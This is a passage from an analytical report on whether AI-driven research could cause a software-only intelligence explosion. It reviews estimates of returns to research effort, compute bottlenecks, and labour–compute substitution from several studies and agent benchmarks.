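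To estimate the equation's three unknowns (λ, β and a constant that converts effort into progress), researchers need to know how much efficiency grew in at least three separate periods. They need more data than this if progress varies randomly. If they have plenty, they can use regression or maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed record most probable. Otherwise, they can use Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of plausible values (the prior) and narrows it as far as the data allow, so the answer depends partly on the prior.

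Even with good data, the estimates of λ, β and *r* depend on whether luck is modeled as affecting each piece of research separately or all the research under way at the same time. Erdil and colleagues report that this choice changes the estimates substantially.

They also point out that a sensible measure of research effort should predict progress better than a model in which effort has no effect (a λ of 0), but often no available measure does so by a statistically significant margin. This means that many records contain too little information to show how useful research effort is, not that effort is useless.

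### Computer chess

The best record comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises how Erdil and colleagues used it. Whenever developers improve the program, they estimate how many points the change adds to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Separate tests show how many points the program gains from more computing time. Erdil and colleagues combine the two to express each improvement as a gain in efficiency. For example, a change counts as doubling efficiency if it adds as many Elo points as doubling the computing time would.

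Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests that the project ran on changes proposed by developers. Using data from 2013 to 2024, they estimated *r* at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95 per cent interval of about 0.53 to 1.12. The threshold of 1 is a little over one standard error above the central estimate, so if the errors are normally distributed, there is roughly a one in eight chance that the true value is above 1.

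Besides its detailed record, chess is useful because the efficiency gain is in running the program. That kind of gain would let a fixed stock of chips run more AI researchers. But each test takes computing time as well as a developer's idea, so the count of tests mixes labour with compute. A chess program is also small and has one narrow aim, so its returns may be a poor guide to those for language models.

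### Four fields with one data point each

Erdil and colleagues also studied image recognition, reinforcement learning (training AI systems by trial and error), linear programming (finding the best allocation of resources under fixed constraints) and SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once). For these fields they had only an average rate of efficiency growth over several years. They measured effort by counting the different authors who published relevant work, and used Bayesian inference to combine these counts with the growth rates.

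The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for SAT solvers. All four are above 1, but none by a statistically significant margin. For image recognition, the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4.

Epoch AI describes each of these estimates as an update on a single data point, so they can't be used to check whether the Jones model fits the field. It gives more weight to the chess result and concludes that the evidence is consistent with a software-only singularity but doesn't strongly support one.

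### Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4

In March 2025, Eth and Davidson built on these results in Forethought's report on automated AI research, adding a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. They based it on a study of how fast different families of algorithms had improved over several decades. On problems with large datasets, the median family became 28 per cent more efficient each year. Employment in computer programming in the United States grew 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and the numbers of bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science grew 25-fold and 20-fold. Eth and Davidson take these figures to mean that research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an *r* of about 4.

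They advise treating this figure especially cautiously. Most programmers don't design new algorithms, so the growth of the profession may be a poor measure of the growth of algorithm research. Also, close to half of the families hardly improved at all, so a slightly different selection could have produced a median, and therefore an *r*, near zero.

Eth and Davidson then make two upward adjustments to the estimates for AI:

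- Other improvements multiply the gains from better training algorithms. These include post-training, better scaffolds, and methods that make a finished model run faster. If training algorithms and these other methods each doubled efficiency over the same period, the total gain would be fourfold, or two doublings instead of one. Eth and Davidson think this could raise *r* by up to a factor of 2.
- Efficiency studies hold performance fixed, so they don't fully capture AI systems becoming able to do new things. Eth and Davidson think that including new capabilities could plausibly double *r* again.

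Their best guess is that *r* is between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty. Applying both adjustments in full would raise the image recognition estimate from 1.4 to 5.6, so their range includes only part of the adjustments.

The reasons for adjusting upwards are sound, but the factors of 2 are judgements, and they apply only to the output. If the extra gains came from workers missing from the author counts, and that group grew faster than the rest, the growth of effort would also have to be adjusted upwards, which would cancel part of the increase in *r*.

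Eth and Davidson later lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of compute. Davidson and Houlden's estimate, which starts from the figure for image recognition, includes a similar adjustment.

### Counting papers

Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the Bayesian method to more recent data on AI. They measured effort by counting the papers published in each area, which they identified using subject labels in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. Their central estimate is 1.89 for language models (90 per cent interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for image recognition (0.73 to 2.09). The interval for reinforcement learning is the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71. Chan and colleagues put the central estimates for all three areas between 1.2 and 1.9.

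Language models are the most relevant of the three, and only their interval lies entirely above the threshold. But that interval reflects uncertainty within the model used to estimate it, and doesn't account for the possibility that papers are the wrong measure of research effort.

The λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01 in the earlier examples are averages from these three fits. Ho and Whitfill regard a λ above 1 as unrealistic, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. They say the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, but hope that their ratio, *r*, is more reliable. If so, the *r* of 1.39 is better supported than the calculation that progress would become ten times as fast within 17 months, because the calculation depends on the difference between λ and β.

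### Estimating *r* from OpenAI's growth

Papers leave out much of what AI companies do, so Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate from the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute after ChatGPT's release. They divided growth rates, which again assumes steady progress. Their inputs are:

| Quantity | Continuous growth rate | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 1.3 | 3.7-fold |
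| OpenAI's staff | 0.85 | 2.3-fold |
| Training efficiency of language models | 1.1 | 3-fold |

To combine staff and compute into one measure of effort, they needed to know how much each contributes to research. They assumed that each input's share of research spending equals its elasticity, which is the result economists expect in a competitive market. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which makes the compute share 59 per cent. A more detailed calculation gives about 75 per cent, and Ho and Whitfill use the average, 67 per cent. With the remaining 33 per cent for staff, the calculation is:

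1. Growth of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15
2. *r* = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96

This is about half the paper-based estimate. Both calculations concern language models, whose training efficiency has grown roughly threefold a year, so most of the gap must come from their different measures of research effort. OpenAI's staff and compute together grew about twice as fast as the research effort implied by the paper-based estimate.

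The estimate of *r* depends much more on the rate of efficiency growth than on the exact compute share. A compute share of 59 per cent gives an *r* of 0.99, and a share of 75 per cent gives 0.93. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, *r* would be about 1.6, and if it grew tenfold, *r* would be 2.0. Counting only staff and leaving out compute would raise *r* from 0.96 to 1.3.

Cunningham and colleagues make a similar calculation. They assume that efficiency, staff and experimental compute are each growing about threefold a year, so *r* is 1 whatever weight each input has. They leave out the compute companies use to run AI systems that do research, because it was probably still a small share of the total. It may not stay small, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

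### The estimates together

Tadepalli's estimate in the table, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is the growth of inference efficiency divided by the growth of staff.

| Source | Field | Measure of effort | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
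| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.6 | |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Authors | 1.1 | |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | Authors | 3.5 | |
| Eth and Davidson | Algorithms of all kinds | Programmers and graduates | About 4 | |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | Judgement from several fields | | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, compute fixed | Adjusted from image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
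| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Papers | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | Companies' staff and compute | 1 | |
| Tadepalli | Inference efficiency | Companies' staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

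The fourteen rows are not independent, so they contain much less evidence than fourteen separate measurements would. Several use the same few efficiency studies, and the ranges from Eth and Davidson and from Davidson and Houlden both build on the earlier estimate for image recognition.

### Ideas from other fields

Measures of research effort usually leave out contributions from other fields and institutions. For example, the Transformer relies on residual connections, a technique from image recognition, and OpenAI's researchers build on academic work. Leaving out this effort biases estimates of *r* only if it grew at a different rate from the measured effort.

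Ho and Whitfill think that staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. If so, including academic research would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise *r*. For example, if half of the useful effort came from outside OpenAI and grew by 50 per cent a year, their estimate of *r* would rise from 0.96 to about 1.4. But they add that academic ideas may be much less useful to the leading companies, because many may not work in very large training runs, in which case the correction would be small.

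Erdil and colleagues note that in a new field, narrow measures of effort often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. Intel's research effort, which grew far faster than the chip industry's, is an extreme case. Narrow measures therefore tend to make *r* look too low. The chess estimate may have this problem. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks, but the count of Stockfish tests doesn't include the decades of research that made neural networks work.

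### Papers, authors and budgets

Measuring research effort by counting papers probably overestimates *r*. A paper based on a thousand experiments counts the same as one based on ten, so the count leaves out growth in the compute behind each paper. It would also understate the growth in research effort if companies published a shrinking share of their work. Counting authors has similar problems, and also leaves out any change in how good the average researcher is.

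Measuring research effort by spending can also cause an error in the opposite direction. When a field already spends heavily, part of any budget increase may go towards higher prices, or towards new researchers who are less productive than the existing ones. Real effort then grows more slowly than spending, so the estimate of *r* is too low. Falling chip prices complicate the estimate, because the same budget buys more compute each year. Cunningham and colleagues recommend subtracting the growth in input prices from the growth in spending, but say that no existing price index suits AI research.

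### What the efficiency figures measure

Most of the efficiency figures cover only the main phase of training. Leaving out gains from post-training and scaffolds makes estimates of *r* too low, as Eth and Davidson argue. Including gains that depended on larger training runs makes the estimates too high, since those gains would not recur with compute fixed.

It is harder to know how using training efficiency affects the estimates when the feedback loop depends on inference efficiency. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how similar *r* is for the two. OpenAI measured both in image recognition. The compute needed to run a system of a given standard halved every 15 months between 2012 and 2017, compared with every 16 months for training. Because the same researchers were behind both, *r* would have been almost the same. That is encouraging for the existing estimates, but it comes from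 one field, before large language models. The reinforcement learning estimate by Erdil and colleagues measures how much data a system needs to learn a task, rather than either kind of efficiency.

Efficiency figures also leave out gains in intelligence, and Ho and Whitfill think this could bias *r* in either direction. If intelligence is especially valuable in research, the true *r* could be higher than the estimates. But if *A* measured intelligence instead of efficiency, it would probably have grown more slowly, and *r* would be lower.

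### Extrapolating to a much larger workforce

Even an unbiased estimate would come from a period when research effort grew at most a few-fold a year. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, today's efficiency gains alone could expand the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years. If λ fell as the workforce grew, *r* would fall too, and estimates from past data would overstate *r* during an intelligence explosion.

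These biases can't be added up, because nobody knows how large most of them are. An *r* of 1 lies within every range in the table except the paper-based range for language models, and the estimate for language models based on OpenAI's growth is much lower. The evidence makes an *r* above 1 plausible, but not much more likely than an *r* below 1.

### Has *r* been constant?

Each estimate is a single number for a whole period. Dividing two average growth rates can't show whether *r* changed within the period, and fitting the Jones model with fixed values of λ and β assumes that it didn't. For most AI fields, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they similarly had to assume that software improved at a constant rate.

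The estimates therefore can't show whether *r* has been constant. Take two imaginary fields in which research effort has doubled eight times:

| | Doublings of effort | Doublings of efficiency, first field | Doublings of efficiency, second field |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the record | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Second half | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Whole record | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| *r* for the whole record | | 1.25 | 1.25 |
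| *r* for the second half | | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Dividing the overall growth rates gives an *r* of 1.25 for both fields. If AI took over the research today and recent returns continued, progress would accelerate in the first field and slow in the second. A rising *r* is also possible, and an average would then understate the chance of an explosion.

If efficiency and research effort had both grown steadily for a long time, that would be evidence of a constant *r*. Ho and Whitfill think the existing evidence is compatible with steady software progress, but they call the evidence quite weak and suggest that progress may have sped up when reasoning models arrived. Faster progress wouldn't by itself show that *r* had risen, because effort has also been growing quickly.

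Detecting a gradual decline would be difficult even with good data. In the earlier example, where λ − β fell by 0.04 with each doubling of efficiency, *r* fell by 0.23 over five doublings, from 1.39 to about 1.16. The chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15 for the whole record. If that record were split in two, the estimate for each half would have a standard error of roughly 0.21, and the difference between them would have a standard error of about 0.3. A fall of 0.23 would be too small to detect, even though it would take *r* more than halfway to the threshold.

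### Data that could reveal a change

To see whether *r* is changing, researchers would need to measure efficiency at regular intervals with the same method, and effort over the same intervals. They could then estimate *r* separately for earlier and later years. Periods when effort grew unusually fast or slowly would be especially useful, because they help separate λ from β. The rapid growth of AI companies since 2022 could provide such a period if there were reliable efficiency figures for each year.

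Companies hold most of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of recent models, the number of researchers and engineers by seniority, and their spending on experiments and on running AI systems for research. Outsiders often have only total headcount, which includes sales and administrative staff. The spending figures would also let them count AI systems as part of the research workforce. Estimates based on human staff alone will become less accurate as AI does more of the work, because they will leave out the fastest-growing part of the effort.

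### Experiments

Ho and Whitfill think that more statistical analysis of the existing records would add little, and propose experiments in three areas:

- Researchers could measure how much software progress comes from better data by changing the data and the algorithms separately. Patel and Han's 2026 experiments with small models did this.
- They could give research teams different compute budgets at random and compare how much each team improves the software. Because chance decides who gets more compute, the results wouldn't be distorted by the best researchers also having the most chips.
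- They could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers need less compute to find improvements.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying labour as well as compute, which would show how well each can replace the other. Such trials are expensive, but AI agents could stand in for some human researchers. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

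Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the debate. Only a few organisations can afford to test ideas at the scale of the largest training runs, and researchers could still interpret good data with the wrong model.

None of the three proposals directly tests whether *r* is constant. One direct test would give similar teams the same time and compute, start some from an old version of a training program and others from a recent one, and compare how much work each group needs to double efficiency. But people and AI systems now know many of the improvements that came after the old version, which would make the early doublings look easier than they were. Repeating the trial every year with the best current software would avoid that problem, though it would take several years to reveal a trend.

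## Whether computing power for experiments limits the feedback

A software intelligence explosion adds AI researchers but no chips. This could slow it down, because AI research involves a lot of trial and error, which takes compute. Researchers often can't predict whether a change will make training more efficient, so they train models with and without it and compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments, and only 10 per cent on the final training runs for its products. If the number of experiments limits progress, a company with millions of AI researchers and the same chips might not move much faster than before.

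Past data can't show how much of the progress came from researchers and how much from compute, because both grew quickly at the same time. If efficiency, staff and compute all triple every year, the data are consistent with progress depending only on researchers, only on compute, or on any mix of the two. These possibilities have very different consequences once compute stops growing. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of *r* from a period of rapid compute growth are likely to be too high for a period without it.

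### How well researchers can replace compute

The answer depends on how easily one input can stand in for the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two in a standard economic formula, or production function:

*F* = [γ × *K*^ρ + (1 − γ) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- *F* is effective research effort, which takes the place of *E* in the Jones model.
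- *K* is experimental compute.
- *L* is research labour, whether human or AI.
- γ (gamma) is the weight of compute.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour.

When σ is 1, the formula becomes *F* = *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ). The table shows how research effort changes as labour grows, with compute fixed and the two inputs weighted equally.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
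|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is below 1, the two are complements, and adding labour alone cannot raise research effort past a ceiling. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and research can eventually rely almost entirely on labour. If it is exactly 1, more labour always helps, but each further gain takes a larger increase in labour.

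According to Forethought, economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87. These values imply ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace of progress. Erdil and Barnett used a manufacturing estimate of 0.7, which is close to the value in the second row. Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note, thinks the figure for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Within that range, the exact value barely affects the pace if the workforce is ten times its present size, but changes it about fortyfold if the workforce is a million times its present size.

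Davidson gives two reasons to distrust the figures from other industries. First, the figures come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Second, estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms gradually find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. AI researchers might make such changes in days or weeks.

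In the Jones model, the three cases lead to different conditions for an explosion:

| σ | With compute fixed, progress keeps accelerating if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | *r* is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | *r* × (1 − γ) is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β is below 0, so that improvements get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu think the last condition is fairly implausible. If improvements got easier to find, a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

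The conditions describe the long run, and progress could accelerate for a while even if σ is below 1. But the returns to extra labour would fall as labour grew. If σ is 0.83 and the weights are equal, 1 per cent more labour at first adds 0.5 per cent to research effort. It adds 0.39 per cent once labour has grown tenfold, and 0.2 per cent once it has grown a thousandfold. If *r* is 3.2 when labour and compute grow together, the return to labour alone starts at 1.6 and falls below 1 after labour has grown about fiftyfold. Acceleration would end there even if improvements became harder to find at an unchanging rate.

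### If compute does two-thirds of the work

The case where σ is 1 is the easiest to apply to existing estimates of *r*, because it needs only one other number, the weight of compute. Ho and Whitfill put this at about two-thirds, based on how OpenAI divides its research spending. Spending shares are informative because a company that got more research from a dollar of chips than from a dollar of salary would move money into chips until the two were equally useful. Cunningham and colleagues note that even if the company gets the balance wrong, the shares still reflect how useful it believes each to be.

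With a weight of two-thirds on compute, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26 per cent (2^⅓ is about 1.26). The returns to research effort are therefore one-third as large as when both inputs double. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to about 0.63, and their estimate for image recognition from 1.26 to 0.42. To stay above the threshold, *r* would have to be more than 3 before the reduction, and only the top of the range for language models, 3.21, is that high.

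The estimate based on OpenAI's growth falls from 0.96 to 0.32. Counting only staff gave 1.3, well above the threshold, but this includes all the progress that the extra compute made possible as if it came from staff.

The size of the reduction depends on the weight. Eth and Davidson halved their range to allow for fixed compute, which corresponds to a weight of one-half. All these reductions assume that σ is 1 and that a fixed stock of chips means a fixed supply of experiments, and either assumption could be wrong.

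### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff. If the relative price of compute halves and a company buys exactly twice as much compute per employee, its budget is split as before and σ is 1. Buying more than that implies a σ above 1, and buying less implies a σ below 1.

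The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from a business database, and compute prices from what cloud providers charge to rent chips. Wages came from financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites. One version of the estimate measures compute by the number of calculations, and the other by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models.

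| Data | σ, counting calculations | σ, counting frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Adjusted using local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors, which allow for errors in the underlying data except in the last row. The last row uses only the changes in relative prices that local pay for skilled workers can explain, in case something else affected both wages and the use of compute.

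In the first version, the 95 per cent interval for the main estimate of σ is about 1.3 to 3.9, so researchers could replace compute quite easily. In the second, it is −0.9 to 0.7. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the interval includes 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The second version's results are qualitatively similar in all of Whitfill and Wu's tests. They say the same of the first version, but its results are less stable. Changing how they calculated compute prices lowered its σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, although not by a statistically significant margin. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too uncertain to rule out a σ below 1.

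### Why counting large experiments reverses the result

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for staff if compute is counted in calculations. But the largest training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, so experiments at that scale became more expensive. If the price of a calculation halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, for example, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. The companies kept paying for bigger experiments instead of relying more on staff, which suggests that staff are a poor replacement for them.

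It isn't clear which version is right. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first. However, if calculations were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

The data on experimental compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they assumed that every company's research compute was always one-third of its training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second version, that assumption holds the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, so the estimate depends only on how headcounts changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio varied.

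The ratio also conflicts with the estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments, which would be nine times the compute used for final training runs. The two sources may distinguish research from training differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but nobody knows whether the error was constant.

### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

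Forethought's note argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than compute, and that better software makes more experiments possible. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs to research then double, so the returns no longer fall by two-thirds. The value of σ also stops mattering, because both inputs grow at the same rate.

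The compute needed for a useful experiment might also fall more slowly than the compute needed to run an AI researcher. Assuming a weight of two-thirds on compute, the table shows how much each doubling of efficiency would have to increase the number of useful experiments for progress to keep accelerating.

| *r* when both inputs grow | Increase needed if σ is 1 | Increase needed if σ is below 1 |
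|---|---|---|
| 1.89 | 23% | 44% |
| 1.39 | 49% | 65% |
| 0.96 | Too low even at 100% | Too low even at 100% |

So the reply doesn't have to be completely right to rescue the feedback loop, provided that *r* is well above 1 to begin with.

The main reply, from Chan and colleagues, is that better algorithms make training and experiments more efficient in the same proportion. If a company uses the gain to train a more capable model, an experiment close to that model's scale takes as much computing power as before, so the number of such experiments doesn't rise. A company could avoid this by keeping its largest model at the same level of ability and using the computing power it saves for research. That would give it more AI researchers and more experiments, but not smarter researchers, so sooner or later it would want to train a better model.

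Davidson replies that if frontier-scale experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years, and it didn't. The largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute during that period, so the world could run fewer experiments at that scale.

This is good evidence that progress doesn't need a growing number of frontier-scale experiments, but weaker evidence about what would happen with fixed hardware, because researchers kept moving to larger scales during those ten years. Each new scale let them find improvements that nobody could have tested before. Forethought's later note on scale-dependent algorithms also argues that past gains would have looked much smaller without the growth in compute. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have to keep finding improvements at the same scale, where the easy ones would run out sooner.

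Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of several studies of algorithmic progress, has pointed to another pattern that suggests the inputs are complements. Software has improved at about the same rate as hardware has scaled up, both before and after deep learning took over, and in other areas of computing. If software progress depended mainly on researchers' ideas, there would be no obvious reason for the two rates to match. But a field that attracts money usually gets more researchers and more computers at the same time, so the rates could match even if researchers and computers were good substitutes.

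Whitfill and Wu's first estimate would also change if experiments had come to need fewer calculations. The companies' effective supply of compute would have grown faster than the raw number of calculations, and its effective price would have fallen faster by the same factor. Correcting both would bring the estimate of 2.58 closer to 1, so compute would look harder to replace.

### Learning from small experiments

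Researchers may not need experiments at the scale of the largest models if smaller experiments can predict the results. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their second version. If an experiment with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute that one large run uses.

A fixed advantage of this kind raises the pace of research once but doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. For acceleration to continue, AI researchers would have to keep learning to predict from ever smaller experiments. In the table row with an *r* of 1.39 and a σ below 1, if smaller experiments had to supply the whole increase, each experiment would have to be as informative as before with about 1/150 of the compute after ten doublings of efficiency.

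Some predictions of this sort already work. Chan and colleagues cite scaling laws, which researchers worked out from small training runs and then applied to much larger ones. They think more research could improve these methods, but warn that experiments with little compute may become less informative as the largest models grow.

The Transformer's advantage grows with compute, so a comparison at one small scale would have greatly understated it. Gundlach and colleagues detected the trend by training small models of several sizes, but they already knew which of the two designs they compared had succeeded. A company choosing between hundreds of new ideas wouldn't know in advance which would succeed.

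### Better experiments and fewer of them

More intelligent researchers could get more out of each experiment by choosing better ideas, designing better tests and stopping failed runs early. Standard estimates of σ don't capture this, because they treat all workers as identical. Forethought's note cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. The median answer was six times. With a σ of 0.71, even unlimited labour could speed up progress only by about that much, so if the guesses are right, such a low limit is hard to believe. But the researchers were guessing about a hypothetical team, and real companies already rely heavily on their best people.

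AI agents currently waste compute. *ComputeWise* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on research tasks with simulated chips, found that eight leading models put only 52 per cent of their chip time into work the answer needed. Removing all the waste would nearly double the useful compute, but that gain can only happen once, and an explosion needs gains that continue. Better judgement about which questions to investigate might save much more, but a benchmark with set tasks can't measure that.

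AI developers could also get around the shortage of computing power by looking for improvements that need few large experiments. Davidson argues that economists' formula treats research as limited by its scarcest input, whereas AI developers may have several independent routes to better systems and need only one to work. They could write better scaffolds, use AI systems to produce training data, or make existing programs run faster. An engineer can usually check whether a program has become faster without training a new model.

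Whitfill and Wu mention one success of this kind, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found improvements to algorithms and cut the training time of a language model by 1 per cent. An explosion would need something like a doubling, repeated many times. The routes that use little compute might together provide that, but some can yield only limited gains, and once the routes were exhausted, progress would again depend on improvements that need large experiments.

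### How research results vary with compute

Companies with more compute have produced more of the major advances in AI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

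But the richer companies also have more money for staff. Epoch AI reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. The companies with the most compute also tend to have the best researchers, so the comparison has the same problem as the historical record. DeepSeek has still produced important methods for making models more efficient, perhaps because a shortage of compute gave its researchers a stronger reason to look for them.

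AI agents allow cleaner comparisons because researchers can run the same agent on the same task many times. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs that used more of their compute budget tended to get better scores. With the agent and model held fixed, the correlation was 0.55 across 312 runs, and it was positive for every combination of agent and model.

More compute didn't necessarily cause the better scores, because an agent whose work is going well may carry on for longer. Among runs that used over three-quarters of their budget, the correlation was only 0.12 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. According to the paper, this doesn't prove diminishing returns either, since these runs differed less in how much compute they used.

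*RSI Arena* (2026) found no such relationship when it compared different agents. Ten agents each had up to 1,000 hours of chip time to train a model, and people then rated the models. The correlation between chip time and rating was −0.21, though ten agents are too few for a precise estimate. One agent used only 19 hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000 hours each. This shows that skill can outweigh a fiftyfold difference in chip time, but the more skilful agent might still have done better with more.

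Two other studies found diminishing returns within a single project. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents typically stopped improving after about nine hours, then used much of their compute on retries, debugging and repeats of similar experiments. The paper attributes this to agents losing track of their work as it accumulates, so better agents might keep improving for longer. *AIRA_2* (2026) fitted an equation to the performance of teams of agents. In the equation, the benefit of adding agents shrinks as they get more time. It fits well, but its form assumes diminishing returns. Larger teams also use more chips, so the study doesn't separate the effect of labour from that of compute.

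The costs of automated research give another clue about σ. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day project in which AI agents worked on post-training. Chip time for experiments cost $10,800, and running the agents made up only 9 per cent of the total bill. The agents spent 3.6 per cent of their time reasoning about what to do, and delays by the agents left chips idle for less than 1 per cent of the chip time.

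If σ were 1, labour's share of research spending would stay the same however cheap labour became. The share was about a third at OpenAI in 2024 and 9 per cent in this project, which is consistent with σ being below 1. The comparison is rough, because the first figure covers a whole company and the second covers one short project with a fixed set of chips. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This points the other way, since it suggests that the company chose to spend relatively more on AI labour when that labour became cheaper. But the share may have started near zero, and much of the growth may reflect AI systems becoming good enough to use at all.

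None of these studies varied labour and compute independently. *RSIGym* (2026) provides an environment in which researchers can change an agent's total budget while keeping everything else the same. To estimate σ, they would also have to run more or better agents without giving them more compute for experiments. If σ is close to 0, the extra or better agents should make almost no difference.

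## What human-only research tasks do to the feedback

Most of the calculations so far assume that AI systems do all the research. If people still have to do part of it, their part can hold back the rest, much as a shortage of experiments can. The size of this effect depends on how many tasks people still do and how well more work on one task can make up for less on another.

### The ceiling set by the remaining tasks

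Suppose a team of researchers spends half its time writing code and half deciding what to test, and AI then takes over all the coding. The researchers can now spend all their time deciding what to test, so they make twice as many decisions. If each decision needs a fixed amount of code, and extra code is useless without a decision, research output doubles and then stops rising, however fast the AI writes code. If AI could do 90 per cent of the work, output could rise at most tenfold, and at 99 per cent it could rise at most a hundredfold.

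In this example the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0. Here σ measures how well one research task can replace another, rather than how well labour can replace experimental compute. If researchers can test two versions of an idea instead of choosing between them, extra code partly makes up for a shortage of decisions, so σ is above 0 and the limits are looser. The table shows research output as a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone, with σ at 0.5.

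| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the human staff | AI labour 1,000 times the human staff | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90 per cent | 11 | 93 | 100 |
| 99 per cent | 11 | 930 | 10,000 |
| 100 per cent | 11 | 1,001 | No limit |

When AI can do only half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises research output by 10 per cent. But when AI labour is only ten times the human staff, increasing the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 100 per cent adds almost nothing.

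### Two conditions instead of one

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli builds this structure into the Jones model. In the standard version, enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds that implausible and splits AI progress into two parts:

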